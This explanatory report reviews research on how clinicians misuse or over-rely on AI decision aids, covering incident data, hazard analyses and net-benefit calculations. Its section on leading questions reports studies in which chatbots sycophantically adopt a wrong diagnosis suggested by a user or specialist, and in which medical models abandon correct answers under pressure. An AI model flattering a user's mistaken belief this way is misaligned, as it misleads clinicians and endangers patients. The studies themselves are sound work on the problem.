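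The tool raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The cited passages also gave some indication of whether the model was right. Among the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

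The table shows how physicians responded when either they or the model had been right at first, but not both.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

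Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have support, but in only 2 of 25 when it didn't. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for keeping the right answer are wide (17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support, 79.2% to 100% without it). But the intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

It is much less certain that the citations caused physicians to switch. The researchers didn't assign supportive or unsupportive passages at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The study also had no group that saw the model's answers without citations, so some of these physicians might have switched after seeing the answer alone.

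Deferring to an answer that seemed supported was usually the right choice. In the 144 cases in the table's left-hand column, physicians ended up right 101 times (93 + 8), but would have been right 121 times if they had always taken the model's answer. Even in the 75 cases where no citation seemed supportive, always taking the model's answer would have given 50 right answers, compared with the physicians' 40. So these physicians lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, although they couldn't have known how accurate the model was.

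That calculation may not hold for everyday use. The experiment included only questions that the tool classified as having enough relevant material, and it gave the physicians short passages with the relevant sentences highlighted. On a busy ward, a doctor may see only a list of links, some to well-known journals, and never open one. The experiment can't show how much a citation persuades a doctor who doesn't read it.

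### Predictions and trial evidence

A prediction about a patient is different from evidence that a treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives the example of a model, trained on past patients, that predicts a patient has two months to live. The doctor must still estimate how much a treatment would help. If most similar patients in the data received the treatment, the two months already include its effect, but if few did, the patient might live longer with it. A doctor who doesn't know which is the case could withhold a useful treatment or expect too much from it.

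Comparing predictions for two treatments is also risky when the model has learned from ordinary medical records. Doctors chose the treatments in those records, whereas a randomised trial assigns them by chance, so the groups should be alike in other ways. If doctors tend to give one drug to sicker patients, those patients may do worse even if the drug is better, and a model that doesn't account for this may recommend the worse drug.

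In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested what physicians do when a model's predictions conflict with a trial's results. They recruited 32 American physicians, half internal medicine residents and most of the rest training in blood diseases and cancer. Each physician considered 12 versions of a case in which a 62-year-old man had newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and chose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment. The researchers had invented both the trial results and the model's predictions.

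The physicians first saw the trial, which always showed better survival with red. They then saw the model's predictions for this patient and chose again. They learned only afterward how well the model had performed in validation and whether its training data included similar patients.

In two of the scenarios, the patient met the trial's entry criteria but the model predicted no survival benefit from red. Of the 32 physicians, 21 (66%) switched to blue when the model predicted similar side effects for the two treatments, and 28 (88%) switched when it predicted worse side effects with red. They switched before they had any information about the model's quality.

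Some of this switching was defensible, because a trial reports an average and this patient had high-risk genetic changes that might affect how well a treatment works. About 40% of people with myeloma wouldn't qualify for the trials behind their drugs, so doctors often have to look beyond trial evidence. Switching without knowing anything about the model is harder to defend, especially when the trial applied to the patient. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that the display may have encouraged this by labelling the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level". The physicians also had to choose one treatment, couldn't ask for more information, and always saw the model second. Any new evidence that contradicted the trial might have led some of them to switch.

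Another patient had kidney disease and was too frail to qualify for the trial. After seeing the model's prediction, 23 physicians (72%) switched to blue. They then learned that the model hadn't been trained on similar patients, and their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. Keeping blue wasn't clearly a mistake, because neither the trial nor the model's training data covered patients like this one. The same disclosure led nine physicians to change their choice in a related scenario, where the model predicted worse side effects with blue.

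Six physicians discussed the first of these two scenarios in interviews afterwards. One treated the warning about the training data as a disclaimer that mattered little because the model had performed well overall, and found it reassuring: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it".

In three scenarios, the physicians also saw the result of a check on whether the model could reproduce the trial's findings in a matched group of patients from ordinary care. Their confidence rose when the check succeeded and fell when it failed, though the changes were statistically significant in only one scenario. Twenty of the 32 physicians were unsure or wrong when later asked to describe the check in their own words.

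## How can use outside a tool's purpose be foreseen?

Many physicians in Hussain's cancer experiment applied a model's prediction to a patient unlike those in its training data. Using a tool on the wrong group of patients is probably the most familiar way to use it outside its purpose. Clinicians can also use a tool in a setting where it hasn't been tested, or for a question it wasn't designed to answer.

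Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe a hypothetical language-model tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes, then types a question. The developer intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer, and not for emergency care. A doctor could go outside that purpose by using the tool on a different patient group, such as a 30-year-old, or in a different setting, such as an emergency department. A general practitioner could also ask it a different question, such as whether a lung abscess can be ruled out, even if the patient and clinic match what the developer intended.

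Doctors can slip particularly easily into using a warning tool to rule out disease, because the screen looks the same for both uses. Suppose a tool flags 80 of every 100 patients who have lung cancer. If doctors refer the flagged patients as well as everyone they would have referred anyway, the 20 patients the tool misses are no worse off than before. But if doctors start cancelling referrals when no flag appears, some of those 20 will lose a referral they would otherwise have had. The tool's error rate is the same in both cases, so testing its accuracy alone won't reveal the danger.

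### General chatbots

General chatbots are not designed for medical use, so any use of one to make decisions about patients is outside its purpose. ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates accidents and tests medical equipment, ranked such use as the top health technology hazard of 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* covers use by patients and clinicians, and lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok as examples.

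In electrosurgery, the surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, and a pad called a return electrode carries the current safely out of the body. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether this pad could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could, which would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI also found chatbots suggesting wrong diagnoses and unnecessary tests, and inventing body parts. The announcement gives no rate for these errors.

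Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which aren't necessarily those behind the most frequent or severe incidents. Chatbots' top ranking therefore doesn't mean that they harm more patients than anything else on the list. According to Advisory Board's *The 10 biggest health technology hazards, according to ECRI* (2026), the criteria include a hazard's public profile, and few technologies had a higher profile than chatbots. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not medical ones such as OpenEvidence, which draws its answers from medical journals.

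That exclusion matters because OpenEvidence may be the tool that hospital doctors use most. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff who look after inpatients at a large American teaching hospital in August and September 2025. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 respondents used one. Of these, 28 named OpenEvidence, two named another medical tool, and six named a general-purpose tool (four of them ChatGPT). Each person could name only one platform, so some OpenEvidence users may also have used ChatGPT.

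National surveys give very different figures depending on the question:

| Survey | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows* | 518 US providers and administrators, December 2025 | 17% had used an unapproved AI tool, and about 10% had used one for direct patient care |
| A survey cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* | Frontline health system staff | 58% had used free general AI tools for work in the past month |
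| American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* | 1,685 US physicians, 2026 | 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024 |

The 58% could include someone who asked a chatbot to tidy up an email, and the Medical Association's 17% includes tools that hospitals have approved, so the best estimate for unapproved tools in direct patient care is about one in ten. The share using general chatbots in patient care could be lower, since "unapproved" also covers medical tools, but people may be reluctant to admit it. Some may not know whether they have broken a rule. TechTarget reports that only 27% of 355 clinicians surveyed in March 2026 said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI.

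Wolters Kluwer commissioned the survey of 518 people and published the survey on policies. It also sells UpToDate, a clinical reference product that competes with free chatbots. In Wolters Kluwer (2026), the head of the company's health division concluded that clinicians should use only "purpose-built" systems. The company benefits if hospitals find the survey figures alarming, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

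### Leading questions

In Bagla's survey, 26 of the 36 people who used AI did so to help confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. A doctor doing this will naturally mention the suspected diagnosis, and chatbots tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy.

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured sycophancy with 200 cases, half of them with images. They gave five chatbots (ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2) three versions of each case, each in a fresh session. The first version asked only for the most likely diagnosis. The second added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular diagnosis, which was plausible but wrong. The third attributed the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist radiologist.

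The chatbots were right 58.8% of the time when the question was neutral and 35.5% of the time when it attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. About half of ChatGPT's right answers changed to the specialist's wrong one. DeepSeek's accuracy fell the least, by 15.5 percentage points. The chatbots' average stated confidence also fell, from 90% to 77%. But when the question included the specialist's opinion, they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so a doctor couldn't have used their confidence to spot the wrong answers.

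The suggestion was always wrong in this experiment, but a doctor's first guess is often right. In practice, the larger problem may be that a chatbot's agreement becomes less informative when the doctor names a suspected diagnosis. Suppose a doctor's suspicion is right in 70 cases out of 100. A chatbot that isn't told the suspicion reaches the same diagnosis in 56 of those 70 cases, and in 3 of the 30 where the doctor is wrong. When the two agree, the doctor is right 95% of the time (56 of 59). Now suppose that naming the suspected diagnosis raises agreement to 67 of the 70 right guesses and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. When the two agree, the doctor is now right only 82% of the time (67 of 82), not much better than the 70% without the chatbot.

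The size of the effect is uncertain. Geduk and colleagues switched off the chatbots' extended reasoning and web search and asked each question once, in Turkish. They cite a study of five leading models on 200 clinical scenarios that found sycophancy in only 7.1% of cases, most often when the user appeared to be someone vulnerable, such as a medical student. Another study they cite found a rate of 58% on medical and mathematical tasks.

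Training a model for medicine doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting a user who insists on a wrong answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a confident user pressed image-reading models to accept a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%, but some models built for medicine did so in more than 95%, partly because they were generally bad at following instructions. These models are old now, but a hospital that steers its doctors from ChatGPT to a medical chatbot still shouldn't assume that it has solved this problem.

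### The comparison with off-label prescribing

Health professionals disagree about whether they should ever use a tool outside its purpose. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people, mostly British patients and health professionals, what professional guidance on AI should contain. The respondents were split on a proposed rule that professionals should use an AI only for its designed purpose.

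Some opponents of the rule thought it would stifle innovation. One pointed to off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for a use that regulators haven't approved, such as a diabetes drug for weight loss. These opponents still wanted some limits, and one suggested requiring ethical approval. Supporters replied that the designed use is the one most likely to have been evaluated and found safe.

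As with drugs, a tool's approved purpose describes what a company chose to test, which may be much narrower than what the product can do. A score meant for adults, for example, might still be the best guide available for a teenager. But a drug stays the same chemical for years, so evidence about an off-label use builds up and remains relevant. Software may change with each update, and its performance can shift when the patients or the hospital's equipment change. One respondent observed that health professionals lack the tools and expertise to tell whether such shifts are still within safe limits.

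An outright ban would also be hard to enforce. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from Swedish physicians surveyed in the winter of 2023–24. Some had used ChatGPT, mostly on personal accounts and devices, for a second opinion or help with a rare case, although it wasn't authorised for clinical use under EU device law. They described using it to fill gaps in their hospitals' own systems. Petersson and colleagues conclude that prohibition alone won't work. Their survey is only weak evidence for that conclusion, because it didn't compare hospitals with and without bans and included only physicians who already used AI. Still, a ban that leaves those gaps unfilled seems likely to make physicians hide their use.

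For a tool with a fixed output, safeguards seem better justified than a ban. A hospital can test a score designed for adults on the records of its own teenage patients before letting anyone rely on it. This check isn't possible for a general chatbot, because each doctor asks it something different.

### Predicting misuse before launch

Developers and hospitals need to know what people are likely to do with a tool. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The misuse can be deliberate or accidental, by professionals or lay people. A manufacturer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because the manual forbids the behaviour that causes it.

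Under the standard, the manufacturer writes down the intended use and the foreseeable misuses, then lists the hazards each could create. It estimates each risk from the likelihood and severity of the harm, adds safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After launch, it watches for misuses it hadn't predicted. Onitiu and colleagues point out that missing a misuse at the start distorts every later step, because nobody estimates or controls a risk that isn't on the list.

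They doubt that this order works for language models, because the user can change the purpose with every question. They propose starting with the different users and the questions they might ask, and then defining the intended use. Another option is to remove the text box. If the lung cancer tool offered only a button marked "assess for referral", nobody could ask it about an abscess. The doctor would lose flexibility, but the developer could test everything the tool could do.

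A second standard, IEC 62366, covers usability. It defines a "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply that the user was careless. The manufacturer identifies situations where a use error could cause harm, tests early designs with small groups of users, and changes whatever confuses them. Representative users then try the finished product in realistic conditions, carrying out the tasks where an error could cause harm.

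Hospitals can also help foresee such use, because they choose a tool's settings and decide which wards get it. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* describes the ninth hazard on the 2026 list as technology whose design or configuration prompts unsafe ways of working. Bad default settings or duplicate data entry can lead staff to use workarounds. The people who know about these workarounds often don't help make the hospital's rules. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 30% of administrators said they were actively involved in developing AI policy, compared with 9% of those who provide care.

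### A hazard analysis for a sepsis dose recommender

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses system-theoretic process analysis to search for misuse systematically. This method looks for accidents that could arise from the way people and machines control a process together, even when no single part has broken.

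The method has four steps. First, analysts decide which losses to prevent, such as harm to the patient or delayed treatment. Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each receives. Third, they consider how each action could be unsafe if someone fails to take it, takes it wrongly, takes it too early or too late, or stops too soon or carries on too long. Fourth, they look for the causes. Hagiwara and colleagues applied this method to software that helps doctors diagnose from images. They found 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them, covering both overreliance on the software and refusal to use it.

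The same method works for a treatment tool. Suppose a company is developing software that recommends an hourly dose of a vasopressor for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Its intended users are intensive-care doctors. The software reads the patient's blood pressure and laboratory results from the record. It isn't meant to decide whether a patient has sepsis. The losses to prevent are organ damage or death from too much or too little of the drug.

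The action to analyse is the doctor's decision to set the pump to a particular dose. For each of four ways this decision could be unsafe, the table gives one cause, a safeguard and a way to test the safeguard.

| Unsafe decision | Possible cause | Safeguard | Test in a simulated ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows a dose that is wrong | A faulty sensor reads the blood pressure too low, so the software recommends too much | The screen shows the reading it used and warns if a second measurement disagrees | Feed in a false reading and count the doctors who give the dose |
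| The doctor ignores a dose that is right | Earlier recommendations were trivial, so the doctor has stopped reading them | The software speaks up only when its dose differs meaningfully from the current one | Run a long session with mostly trivial changes and count the important ones that doctors miss |
| The doctor applies the dose too late | An emergency calls the doctor away, and the patient's condition changes in the meantime | The recommendation expires after a set time or when the blood pressure changes | Interrupt the doctors halfway and count those who use the old dose |
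| The doctor applies the dose to the wrong patient | The patient's blood pressure is low because of bleeding, not sepsis | The doctor must record the cause of the low blood pressure before seeing a dose | Include a bleeding patient and count the doctors who ask for a dose and use it |

"Wrong patient" can also mean a mix-up between two people. A doctor with two charts open might enter one patient's dose for the other, and asking for the cause of the low blood pressure wouldn't prevent that if both had sepsis. This mix-up needs its own row, perhaps with the patient's name and bed number beside the dose as the safeguard. The question about carrying on too long adds another row, because a doctor might accept a dose that was right at midnight and leave it running until morning, even though the patient recovered at three.

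Before running each test, the team should decide what result counts as a pass. It should also measure how the safeguard affects good decisions. The doctors in Festor's simulation stopped 29% of the safe doses, and a warning that doubled that figure might do more harm than good.

Each safeguard then goes through the same analysis, because it can create a new hazard. If recommendations expire, a doctor may be left without a dose at a critical moment and might start writing doses on paper to keep them. If doctors must enter the cause of low blood pressure before they can see the dose, they may select "sepsis" without thinking.

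Hagiwara's own prototype shows how easily this can happen. It compares different methods of explaining the software's diagnosis and can warn the doctor when they disagree. Hagiwara treated a score of 0.4 or less as low agreement, where 1 would mean that two heat maps highlighted exactly the same area. Across 40 test images, the average score for the heat maps was 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so few can have scored above 0.4. A warning based on that threshold would appear for the great majority of images, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it. Hagiwara describes one case as risky because it scored 0.363, even though that is well above the average. They haven't yet tested the prototype with clinicians.

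A bowtie analysis also covers what happens after the mistake. The analyst writes one unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive measures go between the causes and the event, and measures to limit the damage go between the event and the consequences. *Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) presents a bowtie with over-reliance on AI in the middle and proposes preventive measures, some for the design stage and others for after the tool is in use.

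For the dose recommender, the event could be a doctor setting the pump to a dangerously high dose. The safeguards in the table all belong on the left. The right side would include a blood pressure alarm and a nurse who checks the pump and has the authority to reduce the dose without waiting for the doctor. These safeguards would help no matter why the dose was wrong, but a team that looked only at the recommender's screen could easily overlook them. The analyst has to know the unwanted event before starting a bowtie, so it is less likely than the system-theoretic method to reveal a new one.

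### How often, and what is missing

Neither method shows how often a hazard will occur. Suppose the dose recommender makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 1% are unsafe. If doctors fail to stop 17% of the unsafe ones, as in Festor's simulation, patients will be exposed to 17 unsafe doses. If the software's good record makes doctors less watchful and they fail to stop 60%, the number rises to 60. The table would be the same in both cases. Abdelwanis and colleagues left testing how well their proposed measures work to future research, so a hospital can use their diagram as a checklist but not to choose between measures.

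Usability tests can measure error rates, but usually with too few people to catch rare mistakes. If one doctor in 20 would make a certain error, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 doctors in a test will make it (0.95^15). Even if none of the 15 makes the error, that result is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%. Doctors are also likely to be more careful when they know someone is watching than at the end of a night shift.

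The list of hazards may also be incomplete. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis can guarantee completeness, and they left out poor data and faults in the algorithm to concentrate on how doctors and software interact. An analysis of the dose recommender with the same limits would not have considered the faulty blood pressure sensor.

Reports of real incidents can fill some of these gaps by revealing misuses that no analyst had imagined. In August 2026, seven months after publishing its ranking, ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care, and called for more data on them. Calculating a rate would also require counting how often clinicians use these tools without incident, and a hospital can't count the times a doctor consults a chatbot on a personal phone.

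## What harm has misuse caused, and when does it outweigh the benefit?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes the incident reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. In 2023, Lyell and colleagues, who had also run the prescribing experiment, analysed 266 of these reports, dated from 2015 to October 2021, about 25 devices that use machine learning. They separated problems with the device from problems with how someone used it.

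| | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use problem | 18 | 10 (56%) |

By this count, a use problem was 4.2 times as likely as a device problem to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). This ratio isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous misuse is relative to malfunction, because the two are reported differently. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and they must report a malfunction that could injure someone even if it hasn't. More than two-thirds of the reports concerned a single model of mammography machine, mostly because of mechanical faults. A doctor who misuses a tool without hurting anyone usually has no reason to report it and may never notice the mistake. Harmless misuse is therefore probably missing from the 18 use problems, which would inflate the share that involved harm.

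Few of the 18 reports describe a clinician misapplying a recommendation. Eleven were errors in operating the device, such as positioning a patient wrongly for radiotherapy. Six involved a heart monitor sold to the public, which can't detect heart attacks. In five of those, someone having a heart attack got a reading of normal heart rhythm, and at least one person put off seeking help because of it. In the remaining report, which comes closest to the misuse described so far, a clinician gave the insulin dose that the software recommended but not the carbohydrate recommended with it, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

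Two reports described deaths. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings with their own, and the scan missed a failing heart valve. Nobody knows whether the delay in treatment affected the outcome. In the other, an anonymous reporter blamed a death on insulin software that lowered blood sugar too fast, but the manufacturer couldn't confirm that it had happened.

Newer counts are larger but less informative about misuse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reported events for 36 of the 691 devices it covered (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death). It doesn't separate use problems from device problems. Manufacturers had named user error as a possible risk for only 30 of the 691 devices.

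*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined recalls among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem were recalled at roughly three times the rate of the others, though the uncertainty was wide (hazard ratio 3.33, 95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71).

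Ren and colleagues' data show which problems had been reported about recalled devices, not why companies recalled them, which doesn't establish their conclusion that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. Use-related problems were also only slightly more common than the other categories, with software problems reported for 11 recalled devices and output problems for 10.

### Why reports undercount misuse

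Suppose an aid misses a tumour on a scan and the radiologist misses it too. The hospital's record will contain the scan and a report that it was clear, but probably not what the radiologist first thought or whether they looked less carefully because the aid had marked nothing. If the tumour is found a year later, an investigator can't tell over-reliance from a mistake the radiologist would have made anyway. The hospital may file the case as an ordinary diagnostic error without mentioning the software.

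Under-reliance is even harder to detect. When a doctor dismisses a correct warning and the patient deteriorates, the illness is an obvious explanation, and there is no device fault that the manufacturer would have to report.

The database's categories don't help much in identifying misuse. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose meter with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled "malfunction". Many of those malfunctions were attributed to the user, including one who had used expired test strips. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and found that 148 (34.5%) had too little information to tell whether AI had contributed. Misuse of a general chatbot wouldn't normally appear in either study, since both cover medical devices.

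Some reports may instead overstate the user's fault, because manufacturers write most of them and have an interest in blaming the user. In several of the 266 reports, the manufacturer said the device had worked as designed, which can be true even when the design made the mistake likely.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, found no estimate of the number of AI-related injuries per use of a tool by clinicians. They propose that each incident report should record the software version, what the software displayed, how the user responded and what happened next. Without the user's response, even a complete count of injuries wouldn't show how many involved misuse.

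Some studies of drug alerts report adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, which comes closer to a rate of harm. Researchers are only beginning to publish similar figures for language models.

### Following advice through to the patient

Two studies of a network of 16 Kenyan clinics traced a language model's advice further than most research has. Clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, provide most of the care there. In the first study, they could press a button to send the patient's notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

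In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters from 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115, and considered 37 of those a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The clinical officers appeared to adopt 25 of the 115 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

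Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the 1,469 notes the clinical officers wrote before receiving the model's advice, and in 137 the potential harm was severe or life-threatening. The advice led the officers to correct an existing risk in 118 encounters, only about a fifth of the 547. By comparison, they followed more than half of the harmful recommendations. However, the reviewers were working from records and couldn't know which officers would have made the same decision without the advice.

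Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare, so it can't rule out occasional serious harm.

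A panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had issued its most serious alert. It rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, but judged the officer's response unjustified in 716. Only 82 pieces of advice were rated neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice the panel considered sound. Most of the misuse in this sample was therefore probably a failure to act fully on good advice. Such failures rarely lead to incident reports, but they may be one reason the tool improved treatment plans without clearly improving patients' outcomes.

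### Loss of skill

A doctor who depends on an aid may gradually become worse at working without it and at noticing its mistakes. The main clinical evidence comes from a 2025 study at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

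Sánchez treats this result as a signal that needs testing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes. The study had no comparison centres without the software. The four centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, so doctors may have had less time for each. The patients may also have differed in age or sex, which would affect the results because adenomas are more common in older people and in men.

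Even if the software caused the drop, doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have been less attentive because they had grown used to a prompt, in which case a few weeks without it might restore their performance. Three months of follow-up can't distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

Later research hasn't resolved this. Sánchez searched up to August 2026 for studies of how doctors perform unaided after using AI. The review's main findings rest on nine studies, and only the Polish one is of that kind. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also say that loss of skill is poorly quantified. They cite a 2026 colonoscopy study which found that doctors responded less to the software's prompts as a series of procedures went on, but that is closer to alert fatigue than to loss of skill.

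The possible loss also has to be weighed against the benefit of using the software. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which the software raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Suppose detection rises by nine percentage points when doctors use the software, and falls by six when doctors accustomed to it work without it. A centre that used it in more than 40% of colonoscopies would still find adenomas in more patients than before it had the software. Patients would lose out when their doctor had to work without it, perhaps during a breakdown or at another clinic.

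### When imperfect use still helps

A recommender can be worth having even if its users often misuse it. Counting only the cases where the clinician and the system disagree and one of them is right, the calculation is:

net gain = (relative AI reliance × cases where only the system is right) − ((1 − relative self-reliance) × cases where only the clinician is right)

Suppose that in 1,000 cases, only the system is right in 150 and only the clinician is right in 50. Both reliance measures are 60%, so clinicians switch to the right answer in 60% of the first group and give up the right answer in 40% of the second. The table compares this with the reverse situation, which could arise if the system's accuracy falls or a hospital uses it on an unfamiliar population.

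| Per 1,000 cases | System usually right in disagreements | Clinician usually right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the system is right | 150 | 50 |
| Only the clinician is right | 50 | 150 |
| Errors corrected | 90 | 30 |
| Right answers lost | 20 | 60 |
| Net change in right answers | +70 | −30 |

Clinicians rely on the system to the same degree in both columns, but patients are better off only in the first. At these levels of reliance, the recommender's benefit equals its harm when there are two cases where only the system is right for every three where only the clinician is right. A hospital that measured only reliance couldn't tell whether the system was helping or harming patients overall.

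Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an example of this kind of drift in the US Veterans Health Administration, where a risk model's positive predictive value fell over time as its false positives rose. Clinicians who learned to trust a tool when it worked well might keep relying on it, or rely on it more, after it has become worse than their own judgment.

The table also helps to show which kind of misuse does more harm. In the first column, clinicians fail to take 60 available corrections and lose 20 right answers, so under-reliance does three times as much damage as over-reliance. Raising relative AI reliance to 70% would gain another 15 right answers, while raising relative self-reliance to 70% would save only five. In the second column, the same changes would gain five and save 15. Training that makes doctors more sceptical could therefore help in one hospital and do harm in another.

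Decision aids have produced net gains in experiments despite considerable misuse. The physicians in Chanda's study corrected 110 answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. The dermatologists in Küper's study did not distinguish good advice from bad, but they gained a net 57 right answers in 5,352 decisions because the aid was right much more often than wrong.

Hospitals rarely have all the numbers they need to weigh the harm from misuse against the benefit. A randomised trial in ordinary care can avoid this problem because its results already include the effects of any misuse. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). Some radiologists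 probably followed wrong advice, but AI-supported reading still found more cancers overall. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection.

### Errors that matter more than others

Counting right answers treats every error as equally serious. Suppose the recommender in the first column advises whether to admit patients with chest pain. The 90 errors it corrects would all have been unnecessary nights in hospital. Of the 20 errors it causes, 15 are unnecessary nights and five are patients sent home while having a heart attack. If a missed heart attack counts as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary night, the gain is 90 and the loss is 115 (15 + 5 × 20), so the recommender does more harm than good even though it increases the number of right decisions by 70.

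The benefit in the first column disappears if the average lost answer is more than 4.5 times as harmful as the average corrected error (90 ÷ 20). In the second column, the recommender would be worthwhile if the 30 errors it corrected were on average more than twice as serious as the 60 it caused.

In the Kenyan record review, clinical officers adopted 67 harmful recommendations and resolved existing risks in 118 encounters. The second count is larger, but the published counts don't include severity, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit outweighed the harm.

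Choosing the weights is a value judgement, and a patient and a hospital manager might weigh a missed heart attack against a night in hospital differently. A case-by-case sum can also miss effects on other patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that even correct recommendations can cause harm if they generate more referrals than specialists can handle, which makes everyone wait longer.

### When the system is better than its users

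The balance of harm and benefit looks very different when a system is far more accurate than the people checking it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models, on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references scored 22%, and that on more typical emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

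The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, so a physician could have usefully overruled it in at most 17%. Even if the physician was right in all of those, the system would have been right and the physician wrong in 64% of the hard cases. A physician whose only reason to disagree was their own different diagnosis would therefore usually do better to defer.

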